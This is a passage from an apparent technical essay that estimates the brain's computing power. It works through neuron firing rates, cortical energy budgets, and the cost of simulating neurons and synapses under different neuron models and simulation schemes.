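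There are two reasons not to use 0.1 as an average for the cortex. First, Kerr's team measured spontaneous activity, with no task to perform, and Up states suggest a brain that is not fully awake. Second, the measurements come from the upper part of the cortex. *Visually Driven Neuropil Activity and Information Encoding in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex* places the team's work in layer 2/3, where O'Connor and colleagues found that the typical cell was quieter than in any other layer they sampled. *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex* (Barth and Poulet, 2012) reviews recordings from several sensory areas and reports the same pattern, with far more spikes in the middle and deep layers than near the surface.

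The cell-attached recordings are the best guide to an average. The mice averaged 7.35 spikes a second, and the rats in the auditory study averaged 4.9 when no sound was playing, although the rats' figure leaves out zero rates. Both figures are above AI Impacts' range of 0.1 to 2, which depends heavily on the brain's energy supply. They may well be too high for a human brain as a whole, because they come from rodents and the mice were performing a task that relied on the area of cortex being recorded. Even so, they are 14 to 40 times lower than a peak of 100 to 200 spikes a second.

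### Why the typical neuron is not the average neuron

The mouse recordings show how far the median, the rate of the middle cell in a ranking, can fall below the mean. These are the figures from O’Connor and colleagues, with silent cells included:

| Layer of cortex | Neurons | Median spikes a second | Mean spikes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 41 | 0.18 | 3.04 |
| 4 | 27 | 3.48 | 11.96 |
| 5 | 24 | 9.13 | 11.87 |
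| 6 | 14 | 0.48 | 2.30 |
| All | 106 | 1.54 | 7.35 |

In layer 2/3 the mean is 17 times the median. The synapse formula uses the total number of spikes, which is the mean multiplied by the number of neurons. Using the median of 1.54 for this sample would underestimate the total by a factor of almost five. Even if most cortical neurons fire less than once or twice a second, the average may be higher.

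The mean firing rate is higher than the median because firing rates differ by multiples. In an invented example of 16 neurons, one fires at 0.04 spikes a second, four at 0.2, six at 1, four at 5 and one at 25. Each rate is five times the one before, and the neurons are spread symmetrically around the middle rate. The median is 1 spike a second, but the total is 51.84, so the mean is 3.24, and the fastest neuron fires nearly half of the spikes.

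A smooth version of this pattern is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the rates follow the ordinary bell curve. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, then:

**mean = median × e^(σ²/2)**

Hromádka and colleagues reported that this distribution fitted their rat data remarkably well. Their median of 2.8 and mean of 4.9 imply a σ of about 1.06. With that spread, the busiest 16% of neurons should fire 53% of the spikes, and in the recordings they fired 50%.

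The lognormal curve fits the mouse data less well. Among the cells that fired at all, the median rate was 2.63 and the mean 8.47. Under a lognormal curve with those values, the busiest tenth of cells would fire about 60% of the spikes, but in the recordings they fired roughly half. Levenstein and Okun get a closer match from the gamma distribution, which allows for more very slow cells. The choice of curve hardly affects estimates of computing power, because the mean comes straight from the data. Their fitted gamma curve has a mean of 8.5, almost the same as the measured one.

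Researchers have found similar spreads well beyond rodent sensory cortex. *The Flow of Axonal Information Among Hippocampal Subregions* summarises a 2014 review by György Buzsáki and Kenji Mizuseki, whose examples of lognormal quantities include synapse strengths, axon diameters, and spontaneous firing rates in rat, monkey and human cortex. *A Markov model for the temporal dynamics of balanced random networks* cites recordings from sleeping people that show the same shape.

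One explanation is that many factors multiply together to set a neuron's rate. Levenstein and Okun describe a more specific mechanism. Excitatory and inhibitory inputs to a cortical neuron roughly cancel, so its voltage usually stays below the firing threshold and crosses it only through chance fluctuations. Under these conditions, the firing rate climbs more and more steeply as the average voltage rises, so small, evenly spread differences in voltage between neurons produce large, lopsided differences in rate.

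It is less clear whether the spread is the same everywhere. *Logarithmic distributions prove that intrinsic learning is Hebbian* treats the distribution as constant across the hippocampus, cerebellum and cortex. Levenstein and Okun found clear differences between areas in a large set of probe recordings. Rates were most equal in the thalamus, a relay station for sensory signals, and most unequal in parts of the hippocampus. Their comparison is more convincing because it fits each recording separately and tests the differences. The ratio of mean to median in one region therefore can't be used to estimate the ratio in another.

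### Averaging over synapses

Even a perfect average over neurons may be the wrong number to put in the formula, because neurons with more outgoing synapses should count for more. With rᵢ again as the firing rate of neuron i and kᵢ as the number of synapses it makes, the average the formula needs is:

**Σ rᵢkᵢ / Σ kᵢ = r̄ + Cov(r, k) / k̄**

Here r̄ and k̄ are the unweighted averages over neurons, and Cov(r, k) is the covariance, which is positive if neurons that fire more often tend to make more synapses and negative if they tend to make fewer.

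The correction relative to the average over neurons is the covariance divided by r̄k̄. This equals the correlation between firing rate and synapse number multiplied by the relative spread of each, meaning its standard deviation divided by its mean. The relative spread of firing rates in the mouse recordings is 12.59/7.35, or 1.7. If the correlation and the relative spread of synapse numbers were both 0.5, values invented for illustration, the average over synapses would be 1 + 0.5 × 1.7 × 0.5 = 1.43 times the average over neurons. A correction this size is small compared with the other uncertainties.

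The mismatch can be much larger between regions. The cerebellum is the obvious place to look because it has about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Its output neurons, the Purkinje cells, fire tens of times a second, but cerebellar granule cells outnumber them by more than a thousand to one and so determine the cerebellum's average. Each granule cell receives only a few synapses but makes considerably more, and the number it makes is the one that matters here.

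Suppose that each of the 69 billion cerebellar neurons makes 300 synapses, or 2.1×10^13 in all. Suppose also that the other 17 billion neurons together make 1.4×10^14 synapses, the total AI Impacts calculated for the neocortex, and each fire once a second. The table shows the results for three possible firing rates in the cerebellum.

| Cerebellar neurons, spikes a second | Average over all neurons | Average over all synapses | Error from using the average over neurons |
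|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 3.2 times too low |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 10 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 3.8 times too high |

A hundredfold change in the cerebellum's firing rate changes the average over neurons by a factor of 30, but the average over synapses by a factor of only 2.4. Most of the synapses in this example belong to neurons outside the cerebellum, so the rate of those neurons has more effect on the average over synapses. The result depends on the assumed 300 synapses per cerebellar neuron. With 1,000 synapses per neuron and a cerebellar rate of 10 spikes a second, the average over synapses would rise to about 4 spikes a second.

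Cortical recordings are therefore more useful for the formula than the cortex's share of the brain's neurons would suggest. The example also shows how hard it would be to justify using a peak rate by pointing to the cerebellum. If neurons in the rest of the brain fired once a second, every cerebellar neuron would have to fire about 770 times a second without a break for the average over synapses to reach 100 spikes a second. None of the human fast-spiking cells that Wang's team drove with injected current could sustain that rate for half a second.

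## What the brain's energy supply says about the average rate

Electrodes sample a few neurons at a time and can miss the quiet ones. Energy use covers all of them, because every spike lets sodium ions into the cell that fires and into the cells that receive its signal, and pumps in the membranes then spend energy pushing the ions out again. Someone who knows the brain's energy supply, the part that would go on other things even without spikes, and the cost of one spike can work out how many spikes the brain can afford:

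**average rate = (energy supply − energy used without spikes) ÷ (number of neurons × energy per spike)**

The energy per spike includes the energy used at all the synapses the spike reaches. The estimate of the average firing rate is only as accurate as the four numbers used to calculate it.

### Merkle's limit

In 1989 Merkle used a rough version of this method to put an upper limit on the brain's computing power. He started from a supply of 25 watts and rounded it down to 10, since much of the energy would not go on useful computation. To find the cost of a spike, he treated the axon as a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Many long axons have an insulating sheath of myelin with a gap about every millimetre, and the spike jumps from gap to gap. One gap and the sheathed stretch next to it have a capacitance of about 9×10^-13 farads. A passing spike discharges this from about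 0.11 volts, and the cell has to recharge it:

- energy per millimetre: ½ × 9×10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5×10^-15 joules
- distance all spikes together can travel: 10 ÷ (5×10^-15) = 2×10^15 millimetres a second

Merkle then estimated the distance between synapses. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, so at a millisecond per synapse, the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in a row. It travels about 100 millimetres, or one millimetre per synapse, which gives a limit of 2×10^15 synapse operations a second. Divided among the 10^15 synapses he assumed elsewhere, that is 2 operations a second each, a fifth of the rate in his synapse formula.

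The weakest part of Merkle's estimate is the distance between synapses. He followed one path through the brain, but an axon in the cortex branches and makes synapses all along its length. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) gives 4,000 metres of axon and 7×10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre of human cortex, or 175 synapses per millimetre of axon. These axons average 0.3 micrometres across, and without myelin they would use about ten times as much energy per millimetre by Merkle's formula. Together, the two corrections raise his limit to about 3×10^16 operations a second, too high to rule out any of the usual estimates. A tighter limit has to include the energy he left out, mainly the energy used by synapses and in keeping cells ready to fire.

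### The cost of a spike in a rodent

Attwell and Laughlin (2001) made the first detailed budget of this kind in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*. Grey matter is the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses. Attwell and Laughlin counted energy in molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells use. The pump uses one ATP molecule to push out three sodium ions.

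They worked out how much sodium must enter a typical rodent neuron to produce the voltage change of a spike, and multiplied it by four. The reason for the multiplication is that potassium ions leave the cell while sodium is still entering, which cancels part of the effect. They then added the cost at the synapses, assuming that a spike reaches 8,000 of them and releases one packet of neurotransmitter at a quarter:

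- spike in the axon, dendrites and cell body: 3.8×10^8 ATP
- synapses: 2,000 packets × 1.64×10^5 ATP = 3.3×10^8 ATP
- total: 7.1×10^8 ATP

Maintaining the resting voltage of the neuron and one supporting cell takes another 4.4×10^8 ATP per second. At 4 spikes per second, the spikes themselves use 47% of the energy for signalling, their effects on receiving cells use 34%, and maintaining resting voltages uses 13%.

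The budget's rate of 4 spikes a second came from recordings, so comparing its predicted energy use with measurements tests that rate. The predicted consumption was 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, or about 40 with housekeeping such as making proteins, and measurements in rats range from 33 to 50. Subtracting the energy used for housekeeping and for maintaining resting voltages from the measured range leaves enough for 2.9 to 5.5 spikes a second. That range includes the 4.9 in the rat auditory recordings and is a little below the 7.35 in the mice.

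### Lennie's estimate for the human cortex

Lennie scaled the rodent energy figures up to human neurons, then used the energy supply to estimate the average firing rate. He assumed that a human cortical neuron makes 17,500 synapses, half of which release neurotransmitter when a spike arrives, and that its axon and dendrites are 2.5 times as long as a rodent's. On these assumptions, a spike uses 2.4×10^9 ATP molecules, 3.3 times as many as in a rat. Just over half of this energy is used for the voltage changes in receiving cells, and about a third for carrying the spike along the axon.

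The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

1. Brain scans show that human cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. At 30 ATP per glucose molecule and 475 grams of cortex, that makes 3.4×10^21 ATP a minute.
2. A drug that blocks the sodium pump cuts energy use by about half, so the pump gets 1.7×10^21.
3. Resting voltages take 1.3×10^21 of that, which leaves 3.9×10^20 for spikes.
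4. Each spike takes 2.2×10^9 ATP from the pump's share, and the cortex has 1.9×10^10 neurons. The average is therefore 0.16 spikes a second.

The change from 2.4×10^9 to 2.2×10^9 looks deliberate, though AI Impacts treats it as a small error. The missing 9% is the energy used to release and recycle neurotransmitter, which is not part of the pump's share.

The third step makes the result fragile, because the energy left for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers. Lennie puts it at 13% of the cortex's consumption. If the pump used 40% of the energy instead of 50%, hardly anything would remain for spikes and the rate would fall to 0.02 spikes per second. With 60% it would be 0.30. Lennie also varied the other inputs one at a time, and the highest rate he got was 0.51, from the highest glucose measurement in the literature. He then changed five inputs together, all in ways that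 understate the energy spikes need relative to the supply, and got 0.94.

### What an average of 100 would take

The same budget shows how much energy a given average rate would require. In the table, the figures for 0.16 to 100 spikes a second follow from Lennie's results, and the last row extrapolates his linear relationship between firing rate and energy use.

| Average rate in the cortex | Cortex's energy use compared with normal | Equivalent to |
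|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 1 | 44% of the brain's normal supply |
| 1.8 | 2.3 | the whole brain's normal supply |
| 13 | 11 | the whole body's normal supply |
| 100 | 79 | 7 times the whole body's supply |
| 200 | about 157 | 14 times the whole body's supply |

If the brain normally runs on 20 watts, the cortex alone would need about 700 watts at 100 spikes a second and 1,400 at 200. Even with Lennie's five generous inputs, the cortex would use up the whole brain's supply at 3.1 spikes a second, and at 100 it would need roughly twenty times that supply.

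Single neurons can still fire fast if most of the others are quiet. With an average of 0.16 spikes a second, one neuron in 312 could fire at 50 spikes a second while the rest are silent, or one in 625 could fire at 100.

Thinking hard does not increase the supply much. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025) reports an analysis by Sharna Jamadar in which a brain working on a task used just 5% more energy than a resting one. Individual regions vary more, and glucose use in the visual cortex rises by about 50% when someone goes from darkness to a rich, flickering display. Lennie estimates that this increase would support 0.8 spikes a second if the neurons had been silent in the dark, or 2 extra spikes a second if they had already been firing at 3 spikes a second.

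### Cheaper spikes

The factor of four in the rodent budget came from the giant axon of the squid. Mammalian neurons are more efficient because their sodium channels have mostly closed before potassium starts to leave. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, replaced the factor of four with a measured 1.24 for cortical cells. This cut the estimated energy for the spike itself by 69% but left the estimate for synapses unchanged. At the same rate of 4 spikes a second, spikes accounted for 21% of signalling energy in the revised budget, and the receptors on receiving cells accounted for 50%.

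The predicted energy for signalling fell from 30 to 20.4 micromoles per gram per minute, while the measured total did not change. The cells may use the difference for housekeeping, as Howarth and colleagues suggest, or to fire more often. If all of it went to spikes, the average rate that the energy supply could support in rodents would rise from 2.9–5.5 to about 4.6–8.8 spikes a second. Howarth and colleagues cite an average within that range, 7.8 spikes a second, in the part of rodent cortex that handles the whiskers while the animal runs through a textured environment. The average they cite there during sleep is 3.8.

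The revised budget is still in use. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), which models sleep in a network of spiking neurons, assigns 16% of total energy to spikes and 44% to synaptic transmission, the same shares that Howarth and colleagues give once housekeeping is included. The 2025 review *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* agrees that earlier budgets overestimated the energy used by spikes, but adds that they may have underestimated the energy used to recycle the packets that hold neurotransmitter. The recycling correction would matter less, because release and recycling together account for 9% of the energy per spike in Lennie's budget, so doubling them would raise that energy by only 9%.

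For the human cortex, the estimated average firing rate depends more on the share of energy available for spikes than on how efficient each spike is. Lennie assumed that half of the cortex's energy goes to things other than pumping ions. Howarth and colleagues cite 50% for the whole brain but only 25% for rodent cortical grey matter, which is the closer comparison. The table repeats Lennie's calculation with the lower energy use per spike, then also increases the share of energy available for spikes.

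| Assumptions | Affordable average, spikes a second |
|---|---|
| Lennie's published values | 0.16 |
| Cheaper spikes | 0.22 |
| Cheaper spikes, 25% of energy for housekeeping | 0.7 |
| Cheaper spikes, 70% of energy for spikes and their effects | 1.2 |
| Cheaper spikes, all of the cortex's energy for spikes and their effects | 1.7 |

The 70% comes from Yu, Herman and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function*. They built separate energy budgets for human and rat brains and checked them against several kinds of measurement, including scans that track labelled carbon through the brain's chemistry. They estimate that signalling takes about 70% of the awake, resting cortex's energy, and that human cortical neurons fire about 1.2 times a second, roughly a quarter of the rate in rats. This rate matches the one in the table partly because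 that row uses their 70% share. Still, the match shows that Lennie's figure is low more because he assigned spikes a small share of the energy than because he overestimated the energy each spike uses.

Lennie's small share of energy for spikes is also defensible. He thought he might have underestimated the energy needed to maintain resting voltages, which would leave even less for spikes. But Yu's team had better measurements to check against, and their figure of 1.2 spikes per second is the best energy-based estimate for the human cortex so far.

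### Why human neurons should fire less than a rat's

A lower rate in humans makes sense if each neuron gets about the same amount of energy regardless of brain size. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%. With a fixed energy supply, a neuron with longer branches and more synapses would have to fire less often.

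*Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality* (Simões, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) cites average rates of 1.15 spikes a second for excitatory neurons in the awake human cortex and 4.3 in the rat. It also cites a rule, derived from glucose use, that the average rate is proportional to grey matter volume to the power −0.15. By that rule, neurons in a brain with a thousand times as much grey matter would fire at about a third of the rate, which is roughly the ratio of the human figure to the rat figure.

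Their own explanation is that activity spreads through the brain in cascades, or avalanches, whose statistics would produce lower firing rates in larger networks even without an energy limit. This fits the animal data only loosely. In their simulated networks, total activity grows as the number of neurons to the power 0.37 or 0.46, while the exponents they derive from animal data are 0.76 for rodents and 0.86 for primates. With a hundred times as many neurons, the rate per neuron would fall by a factor of 12 to 18 in the simulations but only 2 to 3 in the animals. The energy explanation avoids this mismatch, but the animal rates were derived from energy use, so they can't test it independently.

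### From the cortex to the whole brain

AI Impacts turned Lennie's result into a rate for the whole brain by assuming that energy use is proportional to volume multiplied by firing rate. The reasoning is that a spike's cost depends on the area of membrane it crosses, which should be roughly proportional to volume. With 80% of the brain's volume and 44% of its energy in the cortex:

**whole-brain rate = 0.8 × 0.16 ÷ 0.44 = 0.29 spikes a second**

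A high guess of one spike a second for the cortex gives 1.82 by the same formula. AI Impacts combined these figures with animal recordings, divided by ten to correct for missed quiet cells, to get its range of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. It describes the range as based on two fairly weak lines of reasoning.

The 80% and the 44% refer to different amounts of cortex. The 80% goes back to measurements published in 1981. Lennie's 44% is the share of energy used by 475 cubic centimetres of cortex, which is about half the 1981 volume and, by his estimate, 37% of the brain. With 37% in place of 80%, the formula gives 0.13 and 0.84. The same mismatch affects AI Impacts' synapse count for the whole brain. Scaling by volume with 37% would give 3.8×10^14 synapses instead of 1.8×10^14.

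The assumption that energy use is proportional to firing rate is a more serious problem, because it implies that a silent brain would use no energy. In Lennie's budget, 87% of the cortex's energy use would continue without any spikes. The assumption fits the cerebellum even less well. Howarth and colleagues found that maintaining resting voltages takes 54% of the cerebellum's signalling energy, mostly because each granule cell has a very long axon. Doubling the granule cells' rate from 3 to 6 spikes a second raised signalling energy by only 17%, whereas AI Impacts' rule predicts that it would double.

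The brain's total energy use is therefore a poor guide to how fast most of its neurons fire, since most are granule cells. Howarth and colleagues had to guess the rate of 3 spikes a second because nobody had measured the average well. If the neurons of the human cerebellum fired at that rate and all the others at Lennie's 0.16, the average over neurons would be 2.4, just above AI Impacts' range. With the synapse numbers from the earlier cerebellum example, the average over synapses would be only about 0.5. So 0.1 to 2 is still a reasonable range for the synapse formula, but the evidence for it comes from the cortical budgets, not from the extension to the whole brain.

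### Synapses and spikes share one budget

People who estimate the brain's computing power usually choose a number of synapses and a firing rate separately, but the brain's energy supply limits the combination. A neuron with more synapses triggers more voltage changes each time it fires, so each spike uses more energy and the same supply supports fewer spikes.

Lennie's figures show how strong this effect is. His components add up to 2.1×10^9 ATP used by the pump per spike. Of that, 1.2×10^9 goes to 17,500 synapses, or about 69,000 ATP per synapse. The table varies the number of synapses per neuron and holds the rest of his calculation fixed, including the energy used by the axon.

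| Synapses per neuron | Synapses in the cortex | Affordable rate, spikes a second | Synaptic events a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 1.3×10^14 | 0.24 | 3.2×10^13 |
| 17,500 | 3.3×10^14 | 0.16 | 5.4×10^13 |
| 50,000 | 9.5×10^14 | 0.08 | 7.5×10^13 |

Seven times as many synapses produce only 2.3 times as many synaptic events. If the axon's energy use also grew with the number of synapses, as it probably would, events would increase even less. Multiplying the highest plausible synapse count by the highest plausible rate therefore counts the same energy twice. Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second also depends on his estimate of 3.3×10^14 cortical synapses, about twice the number that microscope counts suggest. With fewer synapses, the rate should be higher.

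Other research suggests that Lennie assumed too many working synapses per neuron. Argonne National Laboratory describes electron-microscope research that found fewer synapses per neuron in primates than in mice, whereas Lennie assumed that human neurons have about twice as many as rodent ones. Levy and Calvert's *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* estimates that a neuron needs 2,000 to 2,500 successful synaptic transmissions to fire. In a network where neurons receive as many synapses as they make, that number equals the synapses per neuron multiplied by the chance that each one works. Lennie's figures give 17,500 × 0.5 = 8,750, about four times as many.

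With Levy and Calvert's number, the lower energy use per spike and 70% of the cortex's energy, neurons could average about 3 spikes a second. With all of the cortex's energy, they could average 4.6. An average somewhat above AI Impacts' figure of 2 is therefore possible, but only if synapses are fewer or less reliable than Lennie assumed.

The brain's energy supply also limits synaptic events directly, whatever the number of synapses. By Lennie's figures, the whole brain has about 1.3×10^20 ATP available each second. At 10^16 synaptic events a second, at most 13,000 ATP is available per event, but releasing one packet of neurotransmitter and dealing with its effects takes about 164,000. At most 8% of arriving spikes could therefore trigger a release, even if axons, resting voltages and housekeeping used no energy.

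## Which firing rate belongs in the calculation

Lennie's energy budget gives the human cortex an average of 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, and the later one by Yu and colleagues gives about 1.2. Multiplying either rate by the number of synapses gives the number of synaptic events per second, but a computer simulating a brain may also do arithmetic when no spike arrives, for instance to check whether a neuron has reached its threshold. The amount of extra arithmetic depends on how often the program checks, not on how often neurons fire. Anyone making an estimate therefore has to decide whether to count only the spikes that arrive at a synapse or every time step at which one could arrive.

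### Clocks and events

A clock-driven simulation divides time into steps, often 1 millisecond long, and updates its elements at every step, whether or not anything has happened to them. An event-driven simulation keeps a list of upcoming spikes, jumps from one to the next, and updates only the neurons involved. A hybrid simulation updates every neuron at every step but does nothing at a synapse until a spike arrives there. In outline, a hybrid program looks like this:

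```
for each time step:
    for each neuron:
        update its voltage, using the input due in this step
        if the neuron has fired:
            reset its voltage
            for each synapse on its axon:
                add the synapse's weight to the target's later input
```

Carlsmith gives C2, an IBM simulator of the cortex, as an example of this design. The line that updates the voltage runs once per neuron per step, and the last line runs once per synaptic event.

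Brette, Rudolph and colleagues (2007), in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, give the cost of simulating one second of activity with such a program as:

**c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p**

Here N is the number of neurons, dt is the time step in seconds, F is the average firing rate and p is the number of synapses per neuron, so N × p is the total number of synapses. c_U is the computation needed to update a neuron once, and c_P is the computation needed to deliver one spike to one synapse. Brette and colleagues call this design clock-driven because a clock determines when the neurons are updated.

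The firing rate affects only the second term. Any program that takes every spike into account must do at least this much work, because F × N × p is the number of spike deliveries. If the program also updated every synapse at every step, the second term would become c_P × N × p/dt, and the total would not depend on the firing rate.

Spikes take time to travel along an axon, so the program has to store each one until it is due to arrive. This adds one storage and one retrieval per synaptic event, which makes c_P slightly larger.

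An event-driven program has no separate term for the clock. For each spike, it updates the p receiving neurons, may have to recalculate when each of them will next fire, and puts the new events into its list in the right order. The cost is roughly:

**F × N × p × (cost of an update + cost of predicting the next spike + cost of managing the list)**

The amount of computation in an event-driven simulation is proportional to the firing rate, but each event takes more operations than in a hybrid program, where delivering a spike takes little more than an addition. Exact event-driven simulation also requires a neuron model simple enough for the program to calculate the neuron's state at any later time without simulating the steps in between.

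### The cost of updating a neuron

Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, counted the FLOPs needed to simulate one millisecond of a neuron's activity in eleven different models. His own model has two equations:

**v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I**

**u′ = a(bv − u)**

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, I is the input, and u is a recovery variable that pulls the voltage back down. When v reaches 30, the neuron has fired, and the program resets v and raises u. The constants a and b, and two more used in the reset, determine which type of cell the model imitates. With a time step of 1 millisecond, the first equation takes eight arithmetic operations, the second takes four, and comparing v with 30 takes one, for a total of 13.

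The Hodgkin-Huxley model, the classic account of how ion channels produce a spike, requires much more computation because it has four equations and needs much shorter time steps. Izhikevich counted 120 FLOPs for each 0.1 milliseconds, or 1,200 per millisecond, assuming ten FLOPs for every exponential. The model on his list that requires the least computation is integrate-and-fire, which adds up inputs, lets the voltage leak away and resets it at a threshold. It takes four operations and a comparison per millisecond. He advised against using it because it reproduces few of the 20 firing patterns he considered important, while his own model can reproduce all of them.

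Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) list three claims from the 2004 paper that modellers have widely accepted: the Hodgkin-Huxley model takes too much computation to be practical, Izhikevich's model is as efficient as integrate-and-fire, and Izhikevich's model is more efficient than Hodgkin-Huxley.

The last claim, at least, is doubtful. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long worked out how short the time steps must be for accurate results with three methods of solving the equations. Integrate-and-fire needed the least computation, but Hodgkin-Huxley and Izhikevich's model needed about the same amount as each other. So either Hodgkin-Huxley needs fewer than 1,200 FLOPs per millisecond, or Izhikevich's model needs more than 13, or both.

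The figure of 13 is therefore probably too low for a program that has to follow the equations closely. But the equations only approximate a neuron, and nobody has shown that a simulated brain would need to solve them accurately to do what a brain does. 13 is a reasonable starting point for estimating how much computing power would be enough, though the true requirement could be many times higher.

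### The same brain counted four ways

Suppose a brain has 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses, and its neurons fire once a second on average. Each neuron takes 13 FLOPs per millisecond, and each synaptic event, or each update of a synapse, takes one FLOP.

| What the program computes | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic events only | 10^14 × 1 | 10^14 |
| Neurons every millisecond, synapses when a spike arrives (hybrid) | 10^11 × 13 × 1,000 + 10^14 × 1 | 1.4×10^15 |
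| Every synapse every 10 milliseconds | 10^14 × 100 | 10^16 |
| Every synapse every millisecond | 10^14 × 1,000 | 10^17 |

Every row uses the same firing rate, yet the highest total is a thousand times the lowest. The two clock-driven rows leave out neuron updates, which would add only 1.3% if done at the same time steps.

The 10^14 FLOP/s is a minimum because it includes only the additions at the synapses. A working event-driven program would also have to update a neuron whenever a spike reached it. In this example, each neuron receives 1,000 spikes a second, or an average of one per millisecond. Unless the program could skip some updates, they would take 1.3×10^15 FLOP/s at 13 FLOPs per arriving spike, exactly as much as updating by the clock.

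In the hybrid program, neurons account for 93% of the FLOPs even though synapses outnumber them a thousand to one. The program updates each neuron a thousand times a second and each synapse only once, which cancels out the difference in numbers, and each neuron update takes 13 times as many FLOPs. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith interviewed, thought the computation for firing decisions would be "in the noise" because there are so many fewer neurons than synapses. He would be right if the program updated both equally often.

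The next table shows how the hybrid total changes with the firing rate.

| Average spikes a second | Total with 10^14 synapses | Synapses' share | Total with 10^15 synapses | Synapses' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3×10^15 | 1% | 1.4×10^15 | 7% |
| 1 | 1.4×10^15 | 7% | 2.3×10^15 | 43% |
| 2 | 1.5×10^15 | 13% | 3.3×10^15 | 61% |
| 13 | 2.6×10^15 | 50% | 1.4×10^16 | 91% |
| 100 | 1.1×10^16 | 88% | 1.0×10^17 | 99% |

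With 10^14 synapses, raising the firing rate from 1 to 100 spikes a second multiplies the total computation by only about 8. The synapses require more computation than the neurons only above 13 spikes a second. With 10^15 synapses, that threshold drops to 1.3 spikes a second, and the same increase in firing rate multiplies the total by 44.

Setting the two terms of the formula equal gives the rate at which synapses overtake neurons:

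**F = c_U ÷ (c_P × p × dt) = 13 ÷ (1 × 1,000 × 0.001) = 13 spikes a second**

Brette and colleagues make a similar calculation with 10,000 synapses per neuron, a time step of 0.1 milliseconds and a firing rate of one spike a second. Each neuron then receives an average of one spike per step. Updating a neuron usually takes more computation than delivering a spike, so they expect updates to account for most of the total, even with so many synapses.

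The exact average firing rate therefore matters far less than the choice of neuron model. Across AI Impacts' whole range of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the hybrid total with 10^14 synapses changes by only about 15%.

Carlsmith compares five neuron models by multiplying FLOPs per time step by time steps per second and by 10^11 neurons. The table below adds the integrate-and-fire model and shows how the hybrid total changes when the firing rate rises from 1 to 100 spikes a second.

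| Neuron model | FLOPs | Neuron updates, FLOP/s | Hybrid total at 1 spike a second | Hybrid total at 100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 per 10 ms | 10^13 | 1.1×10^14 | 1.0×10^16 | 91 times |
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 per ms | 5×10^14 | 6×10^14 | 1.1×10^16 | 18 times |
| Izhikevich's model | 13 per ms | 1.3×10^15 | 1.4×10^15 | 1.1×10^16 | 8 times |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 per 0.1 ms | 1.2×10^17 | 1.2×10^17 | 1.3×10^17 | 1.1 times |
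| Deep network imitating one cortical neuron | 10^7 per ms | 10^21 | 10^21 | 10^21 | negligible |
| Detailed model of a cortical neuron | perhaps 10^10 per ms | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | negligible |

A ReLU, a function used in many artificial neural networks, outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Modeling a neuron this way takes so little computation that nearly all of the total comes from the synapses, so using a peak firing rate raises the estimate by almost the full factor of 100. With Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, the peak rate hardly changes the estimate, because the synapses would need more computation than the neurons only above 1,200 spikes a second, which is faster than a neuron's refractory period allows. Carlsmith thinks Hodgkin-Huxley is probably more detailed than necessary and regards the estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for Izhikevich's model as a decent default.

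### When a quiet synapse costs nothing

The hybrid total relies on the assumption that a synapse needs no FLOPs when no spike arrives (the "sparse FLOPs" assumption). Carlsmith adopts it for simple models in which synaptic weights stay the same between spikes. If the assumption is wrong, simulating 10^14 to 10^15 synapses at a thousand time steps a second would require 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, each of which might take several FLOPs.

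One objection is that a synapse is still active between spikes. A spike opens channels in the receiving cell that take several milliseconds or longer to close, so its effect fades gradually. A program that tracked this fading separately at each synapse would have to update every synapse at every time step.

Brette and colleagues explain how to avoid this. Let gᵢ be the conductance of synapse i, which measures how easily ions flow through its open channels. Suppose that it decays exponentially with time constant τ, and that each arriving spike increases it by the synaptic weight wᵢ:

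**dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ/τ, and gᵢ increases by wᵢ when a spike arrives**

If all the synapses have the same time constant, the neuron's voltage depends only on their total conductance, g = Σgᵢ. Adding up the equations gives:

**dg/dt = −g/τ, and g increases by wᵢ when a spike arrives at synapse i**

One variable per neuron replaces a thousand separate synapse variables with no loss of accuracy. In the worked example, updating it takes one multiplication per neuron per millisecond, or 10^14 FLOP/s in total, whereas updating every synapse separately would take 10^17 FLOP/s. A neuron with several kinds of synapses needs one such variable for each kind.

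The shortcut doesn't work for every synapse. Brette and colleagues mention saturating synapses, where a second spike soon after the first has less effect, and synapses with NMDA receptors, whose channels respond to voltage as well as to neurotransmitter. These exceptions matter because NMDA receptors are common in the cortex. A program might still handle them with little computation, but not by simply adding conductances.

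Electrical junctions between neurons are harder to fit into the assumption because current flows through them continuously rather than in separate events. Chris Eliasmith, who builds large-scale brain models, told Carlsmith that a program can treat such a junction as a connection that updates at every step. With one junction per neuron and one FLOP per junction every millisecond, these updates would take 10^14 FLOP/s, as much as all the chemical synapses in the worked example. Neuroscientists think electrical junctions are much rarer than chemical synapses, but they would have to be more than a thousand times rarer to need less computation than the synapses do.

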